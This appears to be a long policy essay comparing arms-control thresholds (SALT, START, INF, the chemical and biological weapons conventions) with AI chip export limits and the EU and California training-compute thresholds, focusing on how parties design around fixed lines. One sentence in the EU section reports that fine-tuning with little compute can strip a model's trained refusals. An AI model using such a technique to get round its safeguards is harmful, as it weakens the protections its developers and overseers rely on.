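American officials made two claims that are hard to reconcile. Gertz (1985), in *Soviet test coding stymies U.S. monitoring efforts*, reported a secret finding that the encryption had kept the United States from identifying the characteristics of new Soviet missiles. Yet the White House said it had convincing evidence of the SS-25's throw-weight. Both could be true if observing the flights made up for the missing data, but the more the encryption hid, the less certain Washington could be that the SS-25 broke the 5 per cent rule.

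### Where the two sides argued

SALT I directed both governments to take compliance questions to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body that the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty provided for. The commission met privately, usually in Geneva. Its members could exchange complaints, settle procedures for dismantling weapons and agree on what a clause meant, but it had no judge and could act only if both sides consented.

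Much of the Standing Consultative Commission's work was highly technical. The CIA's *SCC-XXIX Decision Document*, which prepared American officials for the October 1985 session, covered the dismantling of submarine launchers, the throw-weight of one submarine missile, the range of a bomber and the rapid reloading of anti-missile launchers. The commission could resolve an ambiguity when both sides wanted a clearer rule. In June 1985, for instance, the two sides signed a common understanding on operating air defence and anti-missile equipment at the same time. Reagan acknowledged in his December directive that it might prevent future concerns if both sides observed it.

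The commission did not settle the SS-25 dispute. The Americans raised it there, but the Soviets continued to say they were in complete compliance. The Senate had never ratified SALT II, which would have expired at the end of 1985 even if it had, so by then the treaty was only a political commitment. In May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would stop observing both SALT agreements, and *National Security Decision Directive 260*, published by the State Department, gives Soviet noncompliance as his main reason. A special session of the commission that July did not change his mind. In November the United States exceeded a SALT II limit by deploying its 131st bomber with long-range cruise missiles.

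### Counting types instead of individual missiles

Warheads were harder to count than missile size was to measure, because satellites cannot see under a missile's nose cone. Since about 1970 both sides had been fitting missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile attack several targets. SALT II limited launchers of MIRVed missiles, so each side had a reason to say that a missile carried only one warhead.

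The negotiators responded with counting rules, which some writers now want to adapt for AI. Once a party had flight-tested a type of missile with two or more independently targetable re-entry vehicles, the treaty counted every missile of that type as MIRVed, even if the party had also tested it with one. The treaty also counted every launcher of a type developed and tested for such missiles, except test and training launchers. The SS-19, for example, had been tested with one warhead and with six, so all of its launchers counted. The treaty also counted every ICBM launcher around Derazhnya and Pervomaysk in Ukraine, although some held single-warhead SS-11s.

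SALT II also limited the number of release manoeuvres in a test, "whether or not a reentry vehicle is actually released". This was meant to prevent disguised tests, in which a missile manoeuvres as if it were releasing ten warheads while carrying fewer. Its operators can learn much of what they need from such a flight.

A bomber of a type limited by the treaty could stay outside the count only if externally visible features showed that it could not do a heavy bomber's job. The Soviet Union used 31 Myasishchev bombers as tankers, but calling them tankers was not enough to exempt them. It had six months after the treaty took effect to modify them so that others could see they were unable to attack. One exception to the rule was the anti-submarine version of the Tupolev-142, which the treaty exempted by name although the aircraft was closely related to a heavy bomber.

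Data exchange was the weakest of the SALT II fixes. Under an *Agreed Statement* reproduced by Law Insider, at every regular session of the commission each party would notify the other of changes in its numbers of launchers and bombers. The data base did not contain missile weights, which the parties needed to settle the SS-25 dispute.

### The detail of START I

START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of July 1991, required the parties to declare the throw-weight and dimensions of each missile type and the numbers and locations of their weapons. They also agreed to exchange telemetry and, with narrow exceptions, to stop encrypting it. Inspectors could visit bases to confirm the declarations, and on some visits could check how many re-entry vehicles a missile carried.

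Defining a new type was still difficult. Edward Rowny, an American negotiator, complained in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that the Soviets refused to take throw-weight into account, which he thought was the best measure of a weapon's potential. Under the compromise in the final text, a 21 per cent increase in throw-weight made a missile new only if the length of its first stage had also changed by at least 5 per cent. This gave inspectors something to measure, but it also allowed a party to improve a missile considerably without creating a new type.

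The parties also had to negotiate what counted as payload. According to the article-by-article analysis held by the Federation of American Scientists, throw-weight excluded the shroud, the cover that protects the warheads during ascent, because the Soviets insisted on leaving it out. The State Department's *Throw-Weight Protocol* also covered early test flights, which might not show what a finished missile could do. The first seven did not count towards a new type's greatest demonstrated throw-weight unless one of them exceeded every later flight by more than 20 per cent or 250 kg, whichever was less. This exception prevented a party from demonstrating a heavy payload early and then establishing a much lower official figure with a few light flights.

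START I also limited warheads, and it attributed a number of them to each missile type. For a new missile with one re-entry vehicle, the parties divided 40 per cent of its throw-weight by the weight of the lightest re-entry vehicle tested on it. The missile counted as carrying at least the next whole number below the result. For a missile with a throw-weight of 2,050 kg and a re-entry vehicle weighing 200 kg, the calculation would be 820 divided by 200, or 4.1, so the missile would count as carrying at least four warheads, even if its owner had tested and deployed it with one.

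Parties could lower the number for some existing missiles by removing warheads, which was called downloading. Rowny suspected that the Soviets wanted to download missiles on paper while keeping the spare warheads. Under START I, a party that removed more than two warheads from each missile of a type had to destroy the platform that held them and fit a smaller one. The 1930 naval treaty had no such rule, so Japan could build the Mogami class with turrets it meant to replace.

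Counting rules can also understate a hazard. START I counted a heavy bomber without long-range nuclear cruise missiles as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry. Negotiators favoured bombers because they are slow and therefore less useful for a surprise attack, but the rule made the treaty's warhead totals lower than the real ones. The treaty's detail was also a burden. START I ran to hundreds of pages with its annexes, and both governments had to admit foreign inspectors to some of their most secret sites.

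### The INF Treaty and the 9M729

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 used a simpler threshold, banning all American and Soviet ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km, whether nuclear or conventional. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. Because the ban covered a whole class, any such missile an inspector found would have been a violation. But the right to inspect ended in 2001, well before the main dispute began.

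The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, which encouraged designs just outside those limits. Russia tested its RS-26 ballistic missile to about 5,800 km in 2012, which made it an ICBM and therefore legal under the treaty, and later tested it to about 2,000 km. American officials accepted that it was an ICBM. Schneider (2014) judged Moscow's record much more harshly, arguing in *Confirmation of Russian Violation and Circumvention of the INF Treaty* that the Soviet Union and Russia had consistently violated both legal and political commitments for forty years.

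The dispute over the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile, concerned the 500 km lower limit of the INF Treaty's prohibited range. In July 2014 the State Department accused Russia in its annual compliance report of testing a prohibited cruise missile, but did not name the missile. American officials identified it as the 9M729 in late 2017. A year later Dan Coats, the Director of National Intelligence, explained how they thought Russia had hidden its range. The treaty allowed a party to test a sea- or air-launched cruise missile from a fixed launcher on land. According to Coats, Russia first tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well beyond 500 km, and then from a mobile launcher to less than 500 km. Each series of tests might have looked permissible alone, but together they allowed Russia to develop a mobile missile with a prohibited range.

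Russia denied this. At a briefing in January 2019, its defence ministry showed foreign officers and journalists a launcher and a missile canister and put the missile's maximum range at 480 km. That was 10 km less than the range of the older 9M728, a difference the ministry attributed partly to a heavier warhead. American and most other NATO officials did not attend. Seeing the canister would not have allowed them to determine the missile's range.

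The United States also made little evidence public. It gave the missile's name, the companies involved, an account of the two test series and statements that battalions had deployed the missile. It published no flight data or satellite images of the tests, citing the need to protect its sources. Its NATO allies endorsed the finding in December 2018, and the Dutch government said its own intelligence had confirmed it, but outsiders could not check either judgement. Much stronger evidence, if accurate, came in October 2025, when Ukraine's foreign minister told Reuters that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine, and another Ukrainian official said that one had flown more than 1,200 km. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an interest in making the claim, but a flight of that length would rule out a maximum range of 480 km.

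Moscow made its own accusations, saying that the American Mk 41 launchers at a missile defence base in Romania could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, as the same launchers do on warships. Washington replied that the land version lacked the equipment to do so and that nobody had tested it with such a missile. This dispute was about drafting, because it depended on whether two similar launchers counted as one type. The 9M729 dispute was almost entirely about facts. Both governments agreed that a mobile ground-launched cruise missile with a range of 500 km or more was illegal, but disagreed about how far this one could fly. Allowing tests from fixed launchers was a weakness in the treaty, but if Coats was right, Russia used it to conceal a breach.

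The United States suspended its obligations under the INF Treaty in February 2019, Russia did the same, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later, the United States launched a Tomahawk cruise missile from a Mk 41 launcher on land, and it flew more than 500 km. Russia presented the test as proof of its complaint that the Mk 41 launchers in Romania could fire such missiles, although the Pentagon said that the test launcher differed from those.

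## The chemical weapons ban, defined by purpose and by list

The INF Treaty banned missiles by range, so designers knew exactly which ranges to avoid. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in April 1997, instead bans any toxic chemical that someone holds for a purpose the treaty does not permit. Separate lists specify which chemicals governments must routinely declare and open to inspection.

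### Everything toxic, with exceptions

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the treaty and publishes its text. Article II defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to humans or animals through its action on life processes, whatever its origin. Toxic chemicals and their precursors (the substances used to make them) are chemical weapons unless the holder intends them for a permitted purpose, and the exemption applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Munitions and equipment specifically designed to release toxic chemicals are also chemical weapons.

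There are four kinds of permitted purpose: peaceful activities such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals; military uses that do not depend on toxicity as a method of warfare; and law enforcement. Specialists call this kind of definition a general purpose criterion, because it covers everything in a class unless the holder has a permitted purpose. In symbols, x is a chemical weapon if

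T(x) and not [P(x) and Q(x)]

T(x) is true if x is a toxic chemical or a precursor, P(x) if the holder intends it for a permitted purpose, and Q(x) if its type and quantity fit that purpose. Here "and" joins the conditions for an exemption, so each extra condition widens the ban, whereas in the general formula for thresholds it joined the conditions for a duty, so each extra condition gave a party another way to avoid that duty. A defence laboratory that keeps a few grams of nerve agent to test gas masks meets both conditions for the exemption. If it keeps twenty tonnes, Q is false, and nobody has to establish the director's intent. Designing a new compound does little to avoid the ban, which covers even a compound that nobody had thought of in 1997 once someone makes it for use as a weapon.

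### What the lists are for

Inspectors could not look for everything that meets this definition, because so many ordinary industrial chemicals are toxic. The treaty therefore has an annex of three lists, called Schedules. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) describes Schedule 1 as the most toxic chemicals with a known history as warfare agents, together with their key final-stage precursors. Chemicals on the other two Schedules have more civilian uses. Governments declare their work with listed chemicals, and OPCW inspectors visit the sites.

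Under Article II, the Schedules identify chemicals "for the application of verification measures". A chemical can therefore be legal despite being on a Schedule, or illegal without being on one.

| What someone holds | On a Schedule? | Chemical weapon? |
|---|---|---|
| A few grams of a Schedule 1 nerve agent, to test gas masks | Yes | No |
| The same agent in artillery shells | Yes | Yes |
| Chlorine for treating drinking water | No | No |
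| Chlorine in bombs | No | Yes |

The definition of a chemical weapons production facility combines the two methods. It covers equipment designed, built or used since 1946 to make a Schedule 1 chemical, or any other potential weapon chemical that has no permitted use above one tonne a year in the country. Plants with a capacity below one tonne are exempt. Capacity means the most the plant has produced in test runs under the best conditions or, failing that, what its designers calculated, so an owner cannot qualify for the exemption by running the plant slowly. Because past use counts, a plant that switches to making fertiliser is still covered.

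### Novichok agents

A laboratory that makes enough poison to kill one person produces far less than a tonne. Published accounts had long alleged that Soviet scientists worked on a group of nerve agents, commonly called novichoks, that were more toxic than those on Schedule 1. Yet the Schedules stayed the same from 1997 until June 2020, as Kelle notes.

On 4 March 2018 someone used such an agent in Salisbury, England, against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter. That June the same chemical poisoned two people in nearby Amesbury, one of whom, Dawn Sturgess, died. Britain told the OPCW's Executive Council that Russia was "highly likely" to be implicated, either by design or by losing control of its own materials. It also accused Russia of failing for years to declare weapons programmes dating from the 1970s. Russia called the accusations "unfounded". Several laboratories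 working for the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical.

The argument was over who had used the agent. Using it was illegal even though the Schedules did not list it, and the treaty also required any state that held novichoks as weapons to declare and destroy them, listed or not. The omission mattered for work that a government could present as legitimate, because a laboratory could hold a small amount of an unlisted agent for protective research without the reporting and inspection that Schedule 1 requires.

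Closing the gap took until June 2020, 27 months after the Salisbury attack. *Use of novichok agents*, McLeish's chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes the first part of the process. In October 2018, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of chemicals to Schedule 1. Russia had submitted over 300 pages specifying several hundred compounds, so it complained that this was too narrow and proposed five groups of its own. On 14 January 2019 the Executive Council recommended the three countries' proposal by consensus, but Russia dissociated itself from the decision, which no Council member had done before. In February the Council declined to recommend Russia's proposal because members disagreed about whether the fifth group met the criteria for Schedule 1. In April Russia formally objected to the three countries'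 proposal, and Burundi objected to the rejection of Russia's, so both went to the annual conference of all the parties.

Russia dropped the fifth group in September. The conference then adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019, and McLeish records "a spontaneous round of applause" in *Chemical arms control and disarmament*. According to the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019), no government had to ratify the changes, which would bind every party 180 days after formal notification. The additions included whole families of chemicals as well as individual ones, so a chemist cannot take a compound off the list by altering it slightly if the result still belongs to a listed family.

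Alastair Hay, a toxicologist who attended the conference, told *Nature* that the OPCW "can now keep tabs on these chemicals". The practical change was probably modest. The OPCW's staff had told governments that they did not expect the first proposal to increase inspections significantly. And in August 2020, two months after the listing took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a novichok.

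Listing a chemical lets inspectors ask about it specifically at the sites a government declares. It does little about hidden stocks, and it covers only the poisons that somebody has already thought to list. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, the British government said it was highly likely that Navalny was killed in 2024 with a different toxin, which is not on the Schedules. If that is right, the poisoners broke the ban even though the chemical they used was not listed. Russia denies responsibility for both poisonings.

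Kelle concluded that lists are an inherently limited way to implement a general ban, and recommended that governments reaffirm and clarify the general purpose criterion at their 2023 review conference. That conference ended without an agreed final report.

### Judging intent

The main drawback of a purpose test is that someone has to judge why a party holds something. Anyone applying such a test to AI models would face the same difficulty. The requirement that types and quantities fit the purpose helps with large stocks, but much less with an assassination, because the amount needed to kill one person could also pass for a laboratory sample.

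Sometimes the purpose of a chemical becomes clear only when it is used. Police may fire tear gas at a riot, but under Article I each party undertakes "not to use riot control agents as a method of warfare" (text from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, NTI). An inspector who found a store of tear gas grenades would learn almost nothing about how their owner intended to use them. In its statement, Britain accuses Russia of using riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine, citing a Ukrainian investigation whose methodology the OPCW's staff endorsed, and asks the OPCW to identify those responsible. Russia denies this as well.

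The treaty lets governments formally question one another. In October 2021, 45 governments put four questions to Russia about the Navalny poisoning. Quinn (2021) reports in *OPCW*, a summary of that year's conference, that the 45 found the answers unsatisfactory and that Russia was equally dissatisfied with the replies to its own questions. Unlike the US-Soviet Standing Consultative Commission, the OPCW has laboratories and investigators, but it still cannot make a government explain its actions.

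### Stretching "law enforcement"

A party can also accept that purpose matters but argue for a broad reading of the permitted purposes. The treaty allows "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes", and the word "including" implies that police may use toxic chemicals for something besides riot control, which the text does not specify. Riot control is clearer, because Article II defines riot control agents as unlisted chemicals whose irritating or disabling effects disappear soon after exposure ends.

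The dispute concerned chemicals that act on the central nervous system, as anaesthetics and opioid painkillers do. In October 2002 Russian forces released one into a Moscow theatre where Chechen militants were holding more than 800 hostages. About 130 hostages died, most of them from the chemical. Critics of such operations also worried about what an army could learn from them. Much of the work of turning a chemical into an aerosol and building devices to release it is the same for police as for infantry, so a government could develop a weapon openly and call it police equipment.

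According to its *Condition 10(c) Report* on compliance, the United States sought a ruling partly because of concerns that Iran and Russia were pursuing central nervous system-acting chemicals for offensive purposes. According to the Swiss government's *Understanding regarding the aerosolized use of central nervous system-acting chemicals* (2021), Australia, Switzerland and the United States initiated the proposal that the parties adopted on 1 December 2021.

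The OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) gives the reasoning. The OPCW's scientific advisers had found that these chemicals are not riot control agents, because their effects usually go beyond temporary irritation. They can also have a "very low safety margin" as an aerosol, which spreads unevenly, affects people differently and has to work quickly. Since the type of chemical must be consistent with the purpose, the conference decided that aerosolised use is inconsistent with law enforcement. This argument rests on Q, the fit between the chemical and the purpose, so it applies without anyone having to prove whether a government sincerely wants to rescue hostages or wants a weapon.

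The OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Sixth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2021) records the vote as 85 in favour and 10 against, with 33 abstentions. Russia, China and Iran voted against, and India, Pakistan and South Africa were among those that abstained. Decisions of substance need two-thirds of the members present and voting. If the abstentions had counted as votes, 85 out of 128 would have fallen just short. The supporters made up 44 per cent of the treaty's 193 parties.

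Alexander Shulgin, Russia's envoy to the OPCW, objected that the decision ran counter to the Convention and did not specify which chemicals it banned. He told the Russian news agency TASS that there were about 10,000 such substances, with uses in agriculture, pharmaceuticals and other fields. The decision does leave police forces to work out which chemicals it covers. But it expressly does not address other permitted uses, so it poses no threat to farmers or drug companies. A list of named chemicals would also have left police free to choose an unlisted one.

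Other governments objected to deciding by vote instead of by consensus. The State of Palestine (2021) abstained on principle but said it did not oppose efforts to prohibit the practice. Pakistan's ambassador, whom Quinn quotes, warned that decisions without consensus lead only to politicisation and "hollow grandstanding". Switzerland also regretted the lack of consensus, but said a vote was justified after many years of discussion. A consensus rule would have let any government accused of stretching the exemption veto the decision that narrowed it.

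Adoption by vote left the decision's legal force uncertain. South Korea, which voted in favour, said the decision created no obligations and only recorded a common understanding. Russia can argue that it never shared that understanding. An amendment would have had clearer legal force, but Russia and its allies would almost certainly have blocked one.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The older Biological Weapons Convention has a similar test but no inspectors to check compliance. It opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Article I, in the copy held by NTI, bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventive medicine, protection or other peaceful purposes. The wording is stricter than the chemical treaty's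 in one respect, because it does not list law enforcement as a permitted purpose. But quantity is weaker evidence of purpose in biology, because a laboratory can grow a large stock of bacteria from a very small sample.

The treaty has no equivalent of the Schedules or the OPCW. Parties consult one another about problems and can complain to the UN Security Council, where five governments hold a veto. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the ban, then ran a very large biological weapons programme for most of the next two decades, partly through a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Everything the programme made for use as a weapon was illegal under Article I. Western governments were suspicious, especially after an anthrax outbreak near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat and no inspector had a right to visit. President Boris Yeltsin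 acknowledged the programme in 1992, after defectors had described it.

Governments spent much of the 1990s negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the biological treaty. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch a determined cheat and would expose secrets of its drug companies and biodefence laboratories.

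## Numerical limits on AI chips and training compute

The American export rules on AI chips depend mostly on specifications that manufacturers publish, whereas the chemical and biological bans depend on why someone holds a substance. Chip designers have repeatedly built products that fall just under the export limits. The EU and California have also set numerical limits on training compute, and technical progress makes those limits less effective even if nobody tries to avoid them.

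### The 2022 limits and the 800 series

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued its first limits on AI chips in October 2022 to keep China from using them for advanced weapons and surveillance. Exporters needed a licence, which the bureau would normally refuse, for a chip that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more and scored at least 4,800 for processing performance. The score is the number of operations the chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip scores 4,800 if it does 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers.

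The A100, a data-centre chip from the American designer Nvidia, scored 4,992 and had a link speed of exactly 600 GB/s, so the bureau probably set both thresholds to capture it. The rule covered only chips that met both thresholds, and Nvidia lost less by reducing link speed. Its A800 had the same arithmetic performance as the A100 but, according to AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*, a link speed of 400 GB/s.

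Nvidia then did the same with the more powerful H100, which scores about 15,830, more than three times the limit. An industry source in Reuters' *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800* said the Chinese version, the H800, differed mainly in having its link speed cut to about half. Nvidia would not tell Reuters how the two chips differed. It had said that the A800 met the government's test and could not be programmed to exceed it. The rule also covered any chip "programmable to have" the controlled link speed, so a slow setting that a customer could undo would not have been enough to avoid the controls.

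Slower links do reduce the hazard somewhat, because developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and a chip that is waiting for data does no work. But in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that the reduction was small, explaining that some chips outside the 2022 limits could provide "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models.

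### Performance density and the H20

The October 2023 rule dropped the link test. It kept the 4,800 limit but called the measure total processing performance (TPP), and it set out more exactly how to calculate it because companies had complained that there were several ways to do so. It also added a second measure, performance density, to "preempt future workarounds" (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, 2023). Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its silicon in square millimetres.

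The density test stops a buyer from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. Suppose a chip has a TPP of 4,800 and an area of 800 square millimetres, which gives a density of 6. A designer could divide it into three chips, each with a TPP of 1,600 and an area of about 267 square millimetres. Each would be far below 4,800 but would still have a density of 6. The rule would therefore still cover them, because it applies to any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.

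A lower tier covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. An exporter had to notify the bureau before shipping one to China, and the bureau then had 25 days to decide whether to require a licence. Chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres were exempt if their TPP was below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card, with a TPP of about 5,285, exceeded that limit. Within months Nvidia was selling a Chinese version, the RTX 4090 D, with 11 per cent fewer processing cores and a TPP of about 4,700.

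Nvidia made the H20 for data centres. It does 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2,368, just under the threshold of 2,400. Its silicon is about as large as the H100's, at 814 square millimetres, but Nvidia left much of it switched off. Its density is therefore about 2.9, just under the threshold of 3.2, so an exporter did not even have to notify the bureau.

The H20 can do only about 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic, which is a real disadvantage for training. TechPowerUp, relaying a Reuters report, noted that on one common measure of processing speed the H20 was less than half as fast as the 910B from China's Huawei, although its links were faster. Those links ran at the H100's full 900 GB/s, because the 2023 rule no longer limited them. The controlled measure also left out memory speed, and the H20's memory was faster than the H100's, at 4,000 GB/s against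 3,350. A language model produces text one piece at a time and has to read its weights from memory for each piece, so memory speed often determines how fast it can answer. Developers have also come to train models on large numbers of the models' own answers, so fast answering helps training too.

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned chip companies in December 2023 that if they redesigned a chip around a particular threshold in a way that still enabled AI work, she would put export controls on it the next day. But Nvidia's H20 stayed on sale for more than a year. In April 2025, Nvidia disclosed in a regulatory filing that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed. By August, press reports described another Nvidia chip for China, the RTX 6000D, with a memory bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s, just under a reported new limit of 1,400 GB/s.

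### The H200 rule

By then the government was loosening its controls. That summer the Trump administration agreed to license the H20 in return for a share of the revenue. In December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), the president announced that Nvidia could sell China its second-best AI chip, the H200, in exchange for a payment to the government.

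The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Exporters still need a licence, but the bureau now decides case by case, instead of presuming refusal, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100, about 15,830, and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a vendor's blog post. The rule also names AMD's MI325X. The figures in AMD's *Supercharging AI and HPC* imply a TPP of about 20,918, less than half a per cent below the limit. AMD calculated those figures in May 2024, too early to have designed the chip around the limit, so the bureau appears to have set the limit to accommodate the chip.

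| Rule | Limits | Chip | Figures | What the chip retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Score of 4,800 and links of 600 GB/s | A800 | 4,992; 400 GB/s | All of the A100's arithmetic |
| October 2022 | Same | H800 | About 15,830; about half the H100's link speed | Nearly all of the H100's arithmetic |
| October 2023, gaming chips | TPP of 4,800 | RTX 4090 D | About 4,700 | Nearly 90 per cent of the RTX 4090's arithmetic |
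| October 2023, data-centre chips | TPP of 2,400 with density of 1.6, or 1,600 with 3.2 | H20 | 2,368; density about 2.9 | Faster memory than the H100 and the same links |
| April 2025 | Memory bandwidth, reportedly 1,400 GB/s | RTX 6000D | 1,398 GB/s | Lower memory bandwidth than the H20 |
| January 2026 | TPP of 21,000 and memory bandwidth of 6,500 GB/s, for case-by-case review | H200 and MI325X (existing chips) | About 15,830 and 20,918 | Everything |

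The 2026 rule was evidently written with the earlier chips in mind. A chip qualifies only if it was already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared. For each product, the total processing performance that an exporter ships to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers, so it cannot export a chip that it sells only to China. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, and the exporter must explain any change in the chip's specifications since launch. Any memory connection that does not count towards link speed must count towards memory bandwidth, so a designer cannot exclude memory from the total by moving it off the chip's package.

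These conditions make it harder to design a chip to the limit, but the limit itself is far higher. The H200 has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20, and it is no less useful for training weapons-related models than it was when the bureau presumed refusal. The bureau says the change protects the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China*, a critical forum post, attributes it instead to Nvidia's "relentless lobbying". A supporter could reply that the danger depends on how China's chips compare with America's. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so a Chinese laboratory with H200s would still have chips less than half as powerful as those of its American competitors. That argument justifies raising the limit only if the danger lies in China catching up rather than in what a given amount of computing can do.

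The rule had little immediate effect. A Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (February 2026). The Chinese government was partly responsible. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes it encouraging firms to boycott American chips "unless absolutely necessary", and cites a projection that domestic makers would have half of China's AI chip market in 2026. In August 2026 Nvidia still assumed no data-centre sales in China in its revenue forecast.

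### What Chinese developers could still do

The best public evidence on the H800 comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. In December 2024 it reported that it had trained its V3 model, which was competitive with leading American models, on 2,048 H800s. The run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, excluding earlier research and experiments. Much of DeepSeek's technical report is about coping with slow links. V3 consists of many specialised sub-networks, and the engineers sent each piece of text to sub-networks on at most four servers. They also set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage communication.

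This is strong evidence that lowering the link speed left most of the hazard in place. It also shows part of the burden the lower speed imposed, since those 20 units made up 15 per cent of the chip. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. In its late 2025 report on a later model, V3.2, DeepSeek said the model knew less about the world than leading proprietary models because it had been trained with less compute. DeepSeek has an interest in making its achievements look efficient, and American officials have alleged that it also obtained chips it was not allowed to have. But a company is unlikely to invent a shortage that makes its own model look worse, so its complaints are fairly good evidence that the limits had some effect.

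Chinese firms could also use chips that nobody had exported to China. In its 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security cited credible reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. It extended the licence requirement to the subsidiaries but only asked for comments on renting computing power. The rule applies when a chip is moved, and a firm that rents one in another country does not move it. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* lists third-party computing among the parts of the supply chain that remain open to China.

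Whether Nvidia's conduct counts as avoidance depends partly on what the government wanted. The bureau published precise limits so that companies could keep selling everything below them, and Nvidia did so openly. The A800 and H20 still fit the design route, because Nvidia reduced the capabilities the rule measured and kept as much as possible of the rest. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence* places more of the blame on the form of the rule, arguing that fixed technical thresholds quickly become outdated in a fast-moving industry and then need repeated adjustment. It describes a policy debate shifting towards a sliding scale, which would leave American firms some of the Chinese market while protecting the most advanced chips.

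### Training compute in the EU and California

The EU AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 use thresholds based on the total compute used to train a model, regardless of which chips are used. Under the EU Act, adopted in 2024, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have extra duties, including testing for severe risks and reporting serious incidents. A model is in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have such capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations.

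Under the Act's explanatory recitals, the total covers all computing meant to improve the model before deployment, including the main training run, later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material written by another model). A developer therefore can't get below the threshold by moving work between these stages. Computing used after deployment to reason through a question does not count, although it can improve the answers a great deal.

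A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. With the notification, it may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider has to make the case, and the Commission may reject it. A provider whose model the Commission has designated as posing systemic risk can ask for a new assessment after six months.

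The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 operations, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria: the model's size, the quality or size of its training data, its training compute, its input and output types, its performance on capability tests, and its reach. The Act presumes a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to the model. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations avoids the presumption based on compute, but the Commission could still designate it.

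Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a firm that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new model, with duties of its own, if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the limit is 10^25. A firm that does not know the original figure uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk.

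The one-third rule exempts thousands of small companies from duties written for the largest developers, and the Commission acknowledged that few modifications would currently reach the threshold. But the compute used for a modification is a poor measure of its effect. Researchers have removed a model's trained refusals with fine-tuning that used a tiny fraction of the original compute. Removing refusals can make a model much more dangerous, and a firm could do it while using far less compute than the one-third threshold.

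California's law, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The main duties, including publishing and following a safety framework, apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The law provides no way to rebut the threshold or designate a model below it, so a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations is not covered, regardless of its capabilities. From 2027, a state department must review the definitions each year and recommend changes, which the legislature need not adopt.

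### How fast a fixed line erodes

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. If a capability needs C operations today and efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, then after t years it needs

C / r^t

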